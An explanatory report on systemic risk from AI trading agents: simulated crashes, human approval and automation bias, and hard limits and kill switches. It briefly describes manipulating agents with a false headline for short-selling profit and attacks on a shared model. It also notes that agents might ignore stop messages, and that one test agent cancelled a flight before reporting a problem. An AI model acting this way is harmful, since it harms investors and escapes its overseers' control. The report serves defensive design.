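On 19 October 1987, the main American share indexes fell by 18% to 23%. Many institutions had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy in which a computer model calculated how much to hold in shares at each market level and recommended selling as the market fell. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) describes how falls in the previous week left these institutions with more selling to do, and how other traders tried to sell before them. On 19 October, ten sellers accounted for half of the volume in index futures, excluding market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell). Many of the ten provided portfolio insurance.

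How much portfolio insurance contributed to the 1987 crash is still in dispute. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* says it accelerated the fall because early losses led to more selling. A Boston Fed article, *Stock Market Crashes What Have We Learned from October 1987*, concludes that nobody can separate the causes, and blames the stock market's trading systems for failing to handle the volume of orders. On the New York exchange, reports of completed trades ran more than an hour late.

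In August 2007 the selling spread among hedge funds with similar portfolios. The funds used computer models to buy some shares and sell others short, which should have protected them from market-wide moves. Khandani and Lo, in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, propose that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to meet a lender's demand for cash. Its trades caused losses at similar funds, which then sold as well. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Losses worsened when market makers withdrew money from 8 August. Khandani and Lo call their account speculative because they had to infer it from simulated strategies and public trade records. They also suspect that the funds did not fully understand what was happening.

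The Flash Crash of 2010 was much faster, with share prices falling by about 9%, losing roughly $1 trillion in value, and recovering within the hour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists algorithmic trading as a contributor. These crashes show that automatic selling can spread through a market, but none involved language models, so they don't show how agents would behave in a crash.

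### Client agents with similar risk rules

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a market in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients. The agents follow programmed rules and are not language models, but Kohli used measurements of real language models to set how similar the agents' views are. Each agent belongs to one of a few AI providers and forms views on 20 large American shares. It acts on new views when its client talks to it, which happens more often after large market moves.

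Every agent also runs a daily risk check. Half of the agents reduce their shareholdings when volatility exceeds a target, and 30% of them halve their holdings after their portfolio falls more than 15% from its peak (a drawdown). They trade immediately. Share prices combine real returns from 1990 to 2022, reshuffled in blocks, with the effect of the agents' own trades.

Kohli estimates that the agents' views are equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are. The estimate assumes that one provider serves 80.5% of clients, which is its share of worldwide chatbot use, and that about half of the variation in models' views is common to all of them. The second assumption comes from Ross and colleagues' small sample of models. Under otherwise the same assumptions, even an unlimited number of equal providers would raise the number of independent investors only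 to 3.5.

In the simulation, concentration among model providers did not increase market-wide selling, even though it left the market with few independent views. An agent that prefers one share to another moves money between them, so most of its trades leave the total invested in shares unchanged, whereas a volatility rule moves money out of all shares at once. Kohli therefore concludes that model concentration leads to crowding in individual shares, while the risk rules and immediate trading cause market-wide selling.

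The evidence on crowding is weaker than that on market-wide selling. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones made no measurable difference to extreme moves in single shares. Making each client's views more personal reduced the extreme moves of shares relative to the market by 10% to 15%. So similar views seem to cause crowding, but adding providers may do little to make views less similar.

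Kohli mainly measures how far the agents alone push down the share index over five days, and reports the fall that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. This tail loss was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5%, and 2.16% when they held 15%. Kohli compared the agents with a traditional robo-adviser, an automated service that used the same views and risk rules but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The agents' tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the robo-adviser's. The ratio is uncertain because each comparison used three simulated markets. At a 5% market share, Kohli's estimate of 1.82 has a margin of 0.79 either way, so there could be almost no true difference.

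Feedback plays a small part in these results. In a harsher version, every agent had a risk rule and prices fell in full proportion to sales. When agents held 20% of this market, Kohli estimated κ at 0.06, which would add about 6% to a fall. Most of the selling apparently came from agents reacting to the same market turbulence rather than to one another's sales. However, the method may understate κ because it compares the agents' trades with the previous day's return, and a volatility rule can trigger a sale after a sharp rise as well as a fall.

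The small κ also depends on buyers staying in the market, and market makers did withdraw in August 2007. In another test, Kohli let the agents' price impact grow as the market became more turbulent. The simulated markets held up when the impact could double, but one of the three collapsed when it could triple.

### Why volatility can miss the danger

Kohli's agents barely affected ordinary volatility. The index had an annual volatility of 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, gives a theoretical reason why volatility can be a poor warning. In Aldridge's simplest model, each return is

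β × (direction of the last return) + news

where the direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. If β is positive, traders follow the last move, and if it is negative, they trade against it. For a given size of β, both markets have the same volatility and the same proportion of large losses. But when β is as large as the typical effect of news, runs of falling prices last an average of 6.3 periods in the first market and 1.2 in the second.

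Aldridge recommends checking whether rises tend to follow rises and falls tend to follow falls. In Kohli's market, that test might mislead a supervisor into thinking that the agents were stabilizing the market, because adding agents made daily returns slightly more likely to reverse. The reversals probably occurred because the agents' effect on prices fades over time. Kohli's alternative is an index built from the agents' total net trading, market volatility and price impact. The index explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses across simulated markets that Kohli had not used to fit the forecast, while the concentration of providers explained none of it.

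### Replaying past crashes

Kohli also added the agents to real price records from seven periods of market stress. With 10% of the market, they deepened the 2020 fall by 8.58 percentage points, from 39.7% to about 48%. They added 2.5 points to the fall of 1998 and 1.8 to that of 2011. In the long declines of 2008 and 2022, the agents did not lower the market's lowest point, because they sold early and started buying again before the market reached it.

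The 2020 figure may be too high because the replay treats the actual price record as what would have happened without agents. Investors with volatility rules were already selling in 2020, so the record already includes some of the selling that the simulation adds. The model also omits traders who would anticipate the agents' sales. These traders could steady the market by buying, or deepen the fall by selling first, as some institutions did in 1987.

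### Different rules and slower trades

Kohli tested several ways to reduce the tail loss in markets where agents held 5%. The margins are 95% intervals.

| Change | Effect on tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | 0% (±5) |
| Much more personal views | +6% (±3) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Capping agents at 10% of daily trading once they pass 20% | −35% (±4) |
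| Giving clients different risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| Different rules, slower trades and the cap together | −63% (±4) |

Giving clients different rules helps because they no longer all sell on the same day. One client's agent might start to sell at a volatility of 12% and another's at 16%, but each client still has a limit. With all three changes, the cap took effect on 0.7% of days, compared with 14.6% when Kohli used it alone. Clients' risk-adjusted returns did not measurably fall.

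The best remedy also depends on which rule the agents follow. When all the agents had volatility targets, varying the rules cut the tail loss by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. When they all had drawdown limits, slower trading cut it by 34%, while varying the rules cut it by a statistically insignificant 8%. Kohli's simplified mathematics had suggested the opposite pattern, which is a reason not to choose remedies from the κ formula alone.

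Having more providers did reduce the fall when false information reached only one provider's agents. The market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents and by 0.19% if it served 10%. When the information reached every provider, the fall was about 1.2% in both markets. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, recommend varied models as a defense against an attack on a shared model. Kohli's result supports this recommendation when the attack reaches one provider, but not when it comes through a news feed that every provider uses.

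### Four hundred agents and a false headline

Wang and Saxena began their market simulation by measuring how real language models trade. They told GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash that each held 300 shares in a large company, and gave each model recent prices. In half the cases, they added an unsourced headline saying that the regulator was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the headline appeared, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they almost always sold all 300 shares.

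The models differed more when there was no headline. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases where the price had just fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold in that situation, but it often bought more after a fall if it had just acquired its shares.

Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 agents with these tendencies into a simulated market for one stock worth $100 a share. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, about as long as TradingAgents takes. The market also contained value traders, which bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

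This last rule explains much of how far the price fell. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second. The value traders buy that many when the price is $2.50 too low, and the simulated price fell by 2.6%. Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares, but they can sell them all within four minutes, or 500 a second, and the value traders would buy that many only after a fall of about 6%. The average fall after the false headline was larger, at 9.6%, because each agent sold everything in one order, so the sales came in bursts, and because Wang and Saxena made the market thinner as volatility rose.

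A fall of at least 5% counted as a flash crash. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. Most of this selling was a direct reaction to the headline, not the result of a feedback loop, and would have happened even if the price had stayed at $100. Someone who had sold the share short before posting the headline would have profited from the crash without hacking any agents.

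Feedback matters more when something other than the agents' own selling starts the fall. Wang and Saxena simulated a large sale that lowered the price by 9.2%, similar to the fall in 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the fall deepened to 17.3%, which would correspond to a κ of about 0.47 in the linear formula. But the size of the fall depended heavily on the model. It was 10.8% with Gemini agents and stayed at 9.2% with Luna agents, which did not respond to the price. The DeepSeek result was also based on only nine answers for each market situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the fall ranged from 15.8% to 18.1%.

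The severity of a crash also depends on when agents act. When DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute, the 9.2% fall grew to 35.9%, so faster models could make such crashes worse. When each agent instead had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the false headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents. This staggered timing is probably more realistic, since real agents do not share a clock. But it offers limited protection, because the market still crashed in 97% of runs with 600 agents.

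The simulated share is thinly traded, and it would take more agents to crash a deeper market. When the simulated market was five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026. The comparison assumes that all 1,500 accounts hold $30,000 of the same share and make decisions as the same model would, which seems unlikely for ordinary retail customers.

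### Halts, limits and stop-losses

American exchanges use a circuit breaker to pause trading in shares in large companies after a sharp price move. In Wang and Saxena's version, the price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. This pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

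The researchers also tested controls that most published agent designs lack. An automatic halt blocked new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, without consulting a language model. Hard limits, which the model could not change, capped each position at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. A third control let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

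| Controls | False headline | Ten-minute sale | 2010-sized fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

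Requiring a second source works only against false news, and only if the second source has not copied the first. The halt works whatever started the selling, but it also stops trading needlessly, about 0.6 times in a calm hour with DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents.

The outcome depended heavily on what a loss limit did when an agent reached it. The hard limits stopped the agent from trading but didn't sell its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced them with stop-losses that sold at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limit. The stop-loss that protected the Halden team's $48,000 position would therefore be dangerous if thousands of other accounts had the same one.

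A halt looks especially good in this market because the share is always worth $100 and the value traders never run out of money, so an investor whose agent stops trading only has to wait for the price to recover. Wang and Saxena also tested true bad news that lowered the share's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the halt and the hard limits, the price settled at the new value. But the value traders were still there to buy, and if they had left, as market makers did in 2007, investors whose agents had stopped trading could have been left holding a falling share.

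*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for this problem. In some of its markets, investors who have borrowed money must sell as prices fall. In others, market makers offer to trade fewer shares, and some markets have both problems or neither. A regulator could make borrowers reduce their positions before the crash or place a large standing offer to buy. Lu and colleagues argue that the better choice depends on which problem dominates in the simulated market.

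### When a mixture of models helps

Kohli found that using more providers did not reduce market-wide selling, but in Wang and Saxena's simulation, mixing models did. When the agents were divided equally among DeepSeek, Gemini and Luna, the 2010-sized fall reached 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone. The results differ because Kohli's agents sell in a falling market under a separate risk rule, which stays the same when the model changes. Wang and Saxena let the model decide whether to sell, so replacing some DeepSeek agents with Luna agents removes some of the sellers.

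Mixing the three models did not help against the false headline, which still crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because all three sold on the news. Varying the instructions helped a little more. Wang and Saxena gave agents the outlooks of five different investors, including a long-term saver and a day trader, and the headline then crashed the market in 4% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents, down from 92%. With 400 agents, it still crashed the market every time. The varied instructions also deepened the 2010-sized fall from 9.2% to 12.7% among Luna agents, because those told to follow trends sold as prices fell, whereas Luna agents with a single neutral prompt had ignored falling prices.

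## Human approval and supervision

If each of the 400 accounts in Wang and Saxena's simulated crash had belonged to a customer who had to approve the sale, the orders would probably have arrived over several hours instead of four minutes, because people check their phones at different times. Some customers might have noticed that the headline had no source, but others would have approved the sale without reading the headline.

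Human control over trading can fail in three ways: nobody can stop the system in time, nobody understands it well enough to know when to stop it, or people approve whatever it proposes. Each can happen without the others. If the Halden team makes a bad trade at 3 a.m., its supervisor may understand the system well and still wake up too late. If the team's records omit 1,200 shares it already owns, a supervisor who relies on those records has no reason to use a kill switch, the control that cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. A supervisor who approves every proposal out of habit will let a bad trade through despite having the time and information to stop it.

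### Four ways to involve a person

A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. A firm can require approval only for large or risky orders, or have people choose only the mandate, meaning the assets, strategy and limits within which the agents trade.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | How long they have | What they can change |
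|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every order | Each proposed order and its rationale | Until the price has moved too far, often minutes | Any order, before it goes out |
| Approve orders above a threshold | Only the large or risky orders | The same, but with fewer orders waiting | Those orders, while the rest go out unseen |
| Watch and intervene | Positions, losses and alerts, mostly after the trades | The time before the next trade, from seconds to minutes | Open orders and later trades, but not completed ones |
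| Choose the mandate only | Backtests and reports on past trading | Days or weeks | Assets, strategy and limits, but no single trade |

By default, Robinhood's own agents need the customer's approval for every order. According to Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, requires portfolio managers to approve any trade its system suggests. In AgenticAITA, by contrast, Letteri set the limits and the agents did everything else.

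An approval threshold works better if it applies to the resulting position rather than to each order. If only orders above $50,000 need approval, the Halden team can make its $48,000 purchase without it. If faulty records then lead the team to repeat the purchase on four more days, it will have put $240,000 of its $1 million into Halden without anyone's approval.

The approval screen should take its figures from the broker. A reviewer who saw only Claude's justification for its bitcoin purchase in Alpha Arena would not have known how large the purchase was. Approval must also apply to one exact order, or the agent could change the order afterwards. In Ren and colleagues' design, Authority-Inference Separation, ordinary software checks for the approval and then issues a one-time permission for that trade alone.

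### The time that approval takes

If a team proposes 200 orders a day and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews take almost 17 hours. The main American stock market session lasts six and a half hours, so the firm would need three people doing nothing but reviewing orders. One person would have less than two minutes per order, which is not enough time to phone the water utility about Halden's contract.

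Orders also come in bunches. If a market fall triggers 30 proposals at once, a single reviewer finishes the last one two and a half hours later, when the prices it was based on are out of date. The delay could dampen synchronised selling, but it would also hold up sales an investor urgently needs to make.

Many agent teams trade much less often than this. Letteri's system made 139 simulated trades in five days, which one person could have reviewed in about two hours and twenty minutes a day. But cryptocurrency trades around the clock, so someone would have had to be available at night. Teams that trade once a quarter, like those in Huang and colleagues' portfolio debates, leave plenty of time for review.

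### Whether people catch bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research that divides the resulting errors into two kinds: following wrong advice and missing problems that the system did not flag. Having a person approve orders can at best prevent the first kind, because the reviewer never sees a sale that the agents should have proposed but didn't.

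*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment from finance. In it, 400 employees in South Korea with workplace pensions divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios and could revise their own. The aggressive portfolio had an expected return about 3 percentage points higher than the cautious one and a volatility about 6 points higher. Participants received a bonus based on how their final choice performed in a simulation.

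The advice had a substantial effect. On average, the two groups' final portfolios differed by 37% of the gap between the two recommendations. Most participants (81%) changed their portfolio, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice, typically about halfway.

Half of the participants also read a short explanation of the recommended portfolio. The advice had an effect of 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that explanations made people more trusting or more critical.

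Neither portfolio was wrong, so the experiment measures how far advice moves people, not how well they catch mistakes. Participants also made their own choice before they saw the AI's, and *Trusting the Tool* summarizes earlier research which found that deciding first reduces overreliance. A reviewer who starts from the team's proposal may therefore be easier to sway. However, people who trusted their own judgement often had poor reasons. About 27% believed that their first portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%. The data are from spring 2024, when the advice came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and people may treat AI advice differently now.

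Evidence on how people respond to wrong AI advice comes from outside finance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people made decisions about tutoring with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong and people saw only its answer, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and lay people 76%. A group that saw no suggestions made significantly fewer of these errors. Adding written reasoning or highlighting the relevant text did not solve the problem. Tutors did significantly better than lay people in most conditions with AI suggestions, but not when the only explanation was written reasoning. Written reasoning may therefore cancel some of the benefit of expertise, though the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence for this.

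According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce overreliance when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A reviewer can confirm Halden's contract in a minute if the rationale links to the water utility's announcement, but has nothing to look up if the rationale is only that the contract "strengthens Halden's long-term position."

A firm cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether its reviewers are paying attention, because approving 99% of orders is right if 99% of them are sound. The firm could include some orders it knows are wrong, block them from reaching the market, and count how many the reviewers reject.

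### A unanimous team and a persuasive debate

A person who reviews a team's proposal may face several agents that all recommend the same trade. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to such agreement. They asked 348 online workers to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. After their first prediction, participants received advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time and gave a written explanation.

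People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but having five did not improve accuracy further. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

This suggests that reviewers would scrutinize trades less when a trading team is unanimous and its debate transcript is fluent, but none of these studies tested people who approve trades after reading a debate between agents. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were simple statistical models that did not debate, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

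Experiments with robots give some further support. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment in which people's liking for a topic changed more when they watched a robot persuade another agent than when the robot tried to persuade them directly. In another, watching two robots reach agreement affected people's confidence in an opinion they had already given. A transcript in which the bearish researcher comes to agree with the bullish one could affect a reviewer similarly.

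Agreement among people is often a sign that they are right, because they have usually learned different things. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) points out that a developer can easily run many agents on the same data, so the number that agree doesn't indicate whether they are right. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents within one organization can reinforce one another's errors and create "dangerous false consensus".

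A transcript could also make a reviewer more critical, since it contains the objections as well as the case for the trade. The reviewer would learn from the bearish researcher's argument that one customer will account for a third of Halden's revenue. Showing the agents' first, separate proposals next to the final one is a sensible precaution. If one agent initially proposed holding cash but later supported the trade, the reviewer would still see its dissent.

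### Sending only the doubtful trades to a person

Reviewers can spend more time on each order if software sends them only the doubtful ones. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) cites research in which pauses at moments of real uncertainty matched people's intentions better than either full automation or full manual control. The difficulty is recognizing those moments.

*FinAbstain* (Torres, Cheng and Huang, 2026) proposes a forecasting team that calculates an uncertainty score from 0 to 1. The score rises when the agents disagree, their sources contradict one another, repeated runs give different answers, or the documents are barely relevant. It also depends on how spread out the forecast probabilities are and how poorly calibrated recent forecasts were. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can look for more evidence, make no forecast, reduce the position or refer the case to an analyst.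 A strong enough contradiction between sources always requires human review, even if the agents are confident.

The contradiction score is an average over all pairs of claims, weighted by relevance:

C = Σ rⱼ rₖ qⱼₖ / Σ rⱼ rₖ

Here rⱼ and rₖ are the relevance of two claims, and qⱼₖ is the probability that they contradict each other. Suppose the system finds a false report of Halden's contract (relevance 0.9) and a report that the utility has not chosen a supplier (relevance 0.5). If the probability of a contradiction is 0.9, then C is 0.9, and the case would probably go to a person. But if copies of the false report appear on six websites, most pairs are copies that agree with each other, and C drops to 0.16. Unless the system removes the copies first, the warning could disappear as the false story spreads.

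Ren and colleagues say FinAbstain improves the accuracy of its forecasts. Torres and colleagues, however, state that all their own performance figures are simulated placeholders, so their design has no evidence yet from backtests or live trading.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, measured whether agents refrain from acting when they should, though not in trading. They built 263 pairs of tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. The two tasks in each pair differed in one detail that made it right to act in one and wrong in the other. An agent scored only if it got both right, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Models that were good at completing tasks were not reliably good at refraining from action.

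Some agents declined to continue too late. One cancelled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then reported the problem. A trading team could similarly sell one holding to pay for Halden shares and then decide that the evidence for Halden was too thin. Software that checks for doubt therefore must run before the first order of a plan, not just the last.

Referring hard cases to a person also helps only if that person handles them better than the agents do. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that what matters is the output of the whole system, including the cases passed to someone else. Suppose a team is right on 65% of 150 clear proposals and 45% of 50 doubtful ones, or 60% overall. If a person takes over the doubtful ones and is right half the time, overall accuracy rises to only 61%, and the person spends more than four hours on the work.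 Reporting only the team's 65% on the clear proposals would overstate the system's accuracy.

### Disagreement as an alarm

A firm can use disagreement among agents as a signal to call in a person, but the agents may converge before anyone sees that they disagreed. The firm should therefore measure disagreement before the agents read one another's views. FinAbstain's agents make their first assessments separately.

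When agents share errors, a person can miss most of their mistakes even if any disagreement triggers a review. Suppose five agents are each right 60% of the time, and a person reviews every case in which they are not unanimous. If their errors are independent, the person would see 97% of the majority's mistakes but would have to review 91% of all cases. If the agents instead give one shared answer on 60% of questions and answer independently on the rest, the person would review 36% of cases and see only 33% of the mistakes, slightly fewer than if they reviewed the same number of cases at random. This example treats all questions as equally hard, and reviewing disagreements would work better if agents disagreed mainly on the hard ones.

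Such an alarm would rarely go off with Zhang's three models. They were unanimous at least 95% of the time, but their majority was wrong about 40% of the time. In 1,000 cases where all three made a call, the majority would be wrong in about 400, and the alarm would flag fewer than 50 of those. It would go off more often if the firm also counted a "hold" from one model as disagreement.

Disagreement among the agents is a reason to review a trade, but their agreement doesn't make review unnecessary. A reviewer who checked 30 disputed orders and 10 randomly chosen unanimous ones a day would need three hours and twenty minutes, at an average of five minutes per order. The random checks would help the firm estimate how many bad orders get through when the agents agree.

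### Human judgement during research

People can also give feedback earlier, while a firm is still looking for a strategy. *Alpha-GPT* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, separate from Man Group's AlphaGPT, in which a researcher types a trading idea in plain language. A language model turns the idea into formulas, and a search program tries variations and keeps those that best predict returns in past data. The researcher then reads the results with a written explanation and asks for changes.

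There is little evidence of how much the human contributes. The program's automated search raised the correlation between the formulas' signals and later returns from about 0.01 to between 0.02 and 0.03. The paper's only evidence on human feedback is a backtest on American shares from 2012 to 2021, which improved after several rounds of both search and feedback. Since the search helps by itself, it is unclear how much the feedback added. *Alpha-GPT 2.0* (Yuan, Wang and Guo, 2024) extends the idea to building models and reviewing portfolios but reports no results. When reviewing a portfolio, for example, a researcher might ask an agent to remove risky shares from the day's trading list.

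This arrangement still clearly saves time. The researcher could spend the 17 hours needed to approve one day's 200 orders, about two full working days, on a rule that might then trade for a year. The researcher can also insist on good scientific practice. Fang told AI Street that at Man Group, a person or an agent must state a hypothesis before the backtest and may not reverse the signal after seeing the results.

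But this works because the person approves a fixed formula, which a team of language models doesn't have if it makes its decisions each morning after reading the news.

### Deciding each trade or only the limits

Sury argues that people should keep the final decision, and that the funds using AI well treat language models as fast junior researchers. The commentary's main evidence is that returns fall after the models' training cutoffs, which is a good reason not to let the models decide alone. But human approval improves results only if the approver can tell good proposals from bad ones, and the commentary gives no evidence that portfolio managers can do this.

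The CFA Institute post starts with systems that make thousands of small decisions at machine speed. Nobody can review each one, so the important decision is how to design the system, including its limits and the rules for when to call a person. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England also has doubts about relying on human oversight.

Speed is a weaker argument against human approval for agent teams than for most automated trading. TradingAgents takes about four minutes to reach a decision, so a five-minute review would roughly double the delay, which hardly matters to an investor who plans to hold shares for months. The number of orders and the hours of trading are bigger obstacles. A firm can reduce both by requiring approval only for trades that would noticeably change its portfolio and relying on fixed limits for the rest. Most firms have not yet had to choose which trades need approval.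 *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of the firms had generative AI in production but left few decisions to it.

Limits set beforehand can also loosen over time. The CFA Institute post calls this governance drift, and describes firms that widen a limit to reduce interventions and never tighten it again. Its example is the investment firm Two Sigma, which paid $90 million in January 2025 to settle charges with the US securities regulator. A researcher there had altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. Because a person changed the models, the case is better evidence for controlling who can alter a system than for the claim that firms gradually hand decisions to machines.

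The post recommends that investment committees regularly review how often agents trade close to their limits and where people have overruled them. If the Halden team's reviewers fall behind and the firm raises the approval threshold from $50,000 to $100,000, the review would show fewer orders waiting for approval. The committee would also need to see how many orders between those amounts are now placed without human review.

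## Trading limits and stops outside the model

Even when no person reviews an order, ordinary software can enforce hard limits on orders, positions and losses. The principle is that the model proposes a trade and separate software authorizes it.

Conventional trading algorithms already work under such limits. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets technical requirements for investment firms that trade by algorithm. The American equivalent, the Market Access Rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), covers brokers and dealers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. The broker must keep its financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's agent cannot alter them.

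### From proposal to exchange

Suppose the Halden team's fund-manager agent approves an order for 1,200 shares at about $40. The firm sets most of the figures under the two rules, so the ones below are invented.

The software first checks whether Halden is on a list of shares that the team may trade. If an agent confuses two ticker symbols, this check stops it from buying shares the firm never approved, but not from buying the wrong shares on the list. The check also doesn't stop a purchase based on a false story about an approved company.

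A price collar rejects orders priced too far from a reference, such as the last trade. If Halden last traded at $40, a 3% collar accepts prices from $38.80 to $41.20, so it stops an agent that misplaces a decimal point and offers $400. It does not test whether the market price makes sense. If Halden is worth $30 without its contract, an order at $40 still passes. When the reference is the last trade, the collar also moves down as the price falls. After 20 sales, each 1% below the last, Halden would trade at about $32.70, although no single order had broken the limit. RTS 6 requires collars on single orders and over a set period, and the second kind can catch such a slide.

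The next control caps the value and volume of each order. Caps of $60,000 and 2,000 shares would block an order for 120,000 shares but allow the team's $48,000 order. They would also allow the same order on each of the next four days if faulty records led the team to repeat it. The US rule also requires brokers to reject orders that look like duplicates, but purchases a day apart may look deliberate. According to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, expects firms to add up related orders so that a large order split into pieces still counts as large.

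A position limit would catch the repeated purchases. If the team may hold at most $100,000 of Halden, the software allows the first two orders, which total $96,000, and blocks the third. This works only if the software takes the holdings from the broker and not from the agents' records. RTS 6 requires firms to compare their own logs with the records of brokers and exchanges, in real time if those records arrive in real time. Firms must also count every order toward the limit as soon as it goes out. Otherwise the team could send five orders before the broker reported the first purchase, and all five would pass.

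Limits on single shares don't cap risks that several shares have in common. The team could still put its whole $1 million into companies that depend on city water budgets, with $100,000 in each of ten. The US rule therefore requires a limit on each customer's total exposure and another on the broker's, with finer limits by sector or security where appropriate.

A loss limit stops the team from trading once it has lost a set amount, say $20,000 in a day. It ends a run of bad trades whatever their cause, but only after the loss. If the team holds $100,000 of Halden shares and they open 30% lower because the water utility has denied the contract, the team has lost $30,000 before the limit takes effect.

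The last checks stop a program stuck in a loop. RTS 6 requires a maximum number of messages (new orders, changes and cancellations) and a throttle that disables the system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee switches it back on. A maximum designed for high-speed trading would never stop the Halden team, which takes four minutes per decision and can send only about 15 orders an hour if it works on one share at a time. The team's maximum has to be far lower.

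RTS 6 lets a firm temporarily override a failed check for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk department verifies the trade and a designated person authorizes it. According to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, hard blocks, which reject an order automatically, are mandatory, and ESMA strongly recommends adding soft blocks, which only warn the trader. If the trader is a language model, a warning is just more text for it to consider, so a soft block should alert a person instead.

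### Alerts, kill switches and circuit breakers

After an order is sent, RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor the system in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an unusual event. An alert can reveal a problem that the limits were not designed to catch, but somebody has to act on it to stop the trading. Five ordinary-looking purchases spread over five days may never trigger an alert.

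Staff use a kill switch to stop trading when they no longer trust the system, though it cannot reverse completed trades. Under RTS 6, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses, and must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. It must also be able to shut the algorithm down without disrupting the market. For an agent team, the switch has to cut the connection to the broker, because the agents might not follow a message telling them to stop.

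ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) recommends that a firm be able to suspend an outside provider's algorithm without the provider's consent. It also suggests retesting a system after changes to its risk thresholds or kill-switch logic. The briefing draws on a 2024 review of pre-trade controls, which followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had such controls, but ESMA found their implementation "not always robust".

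Kill switches for AI may be less common. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. The figure is not specific to trading.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires EU exchanges to be able to manage volatility, for example with circuit breakers, and to suspend a member's access. Exchanges must also limit how many orders each member sends per second and be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders on request, according to the text of the rules on the legal information service Better Regulation.

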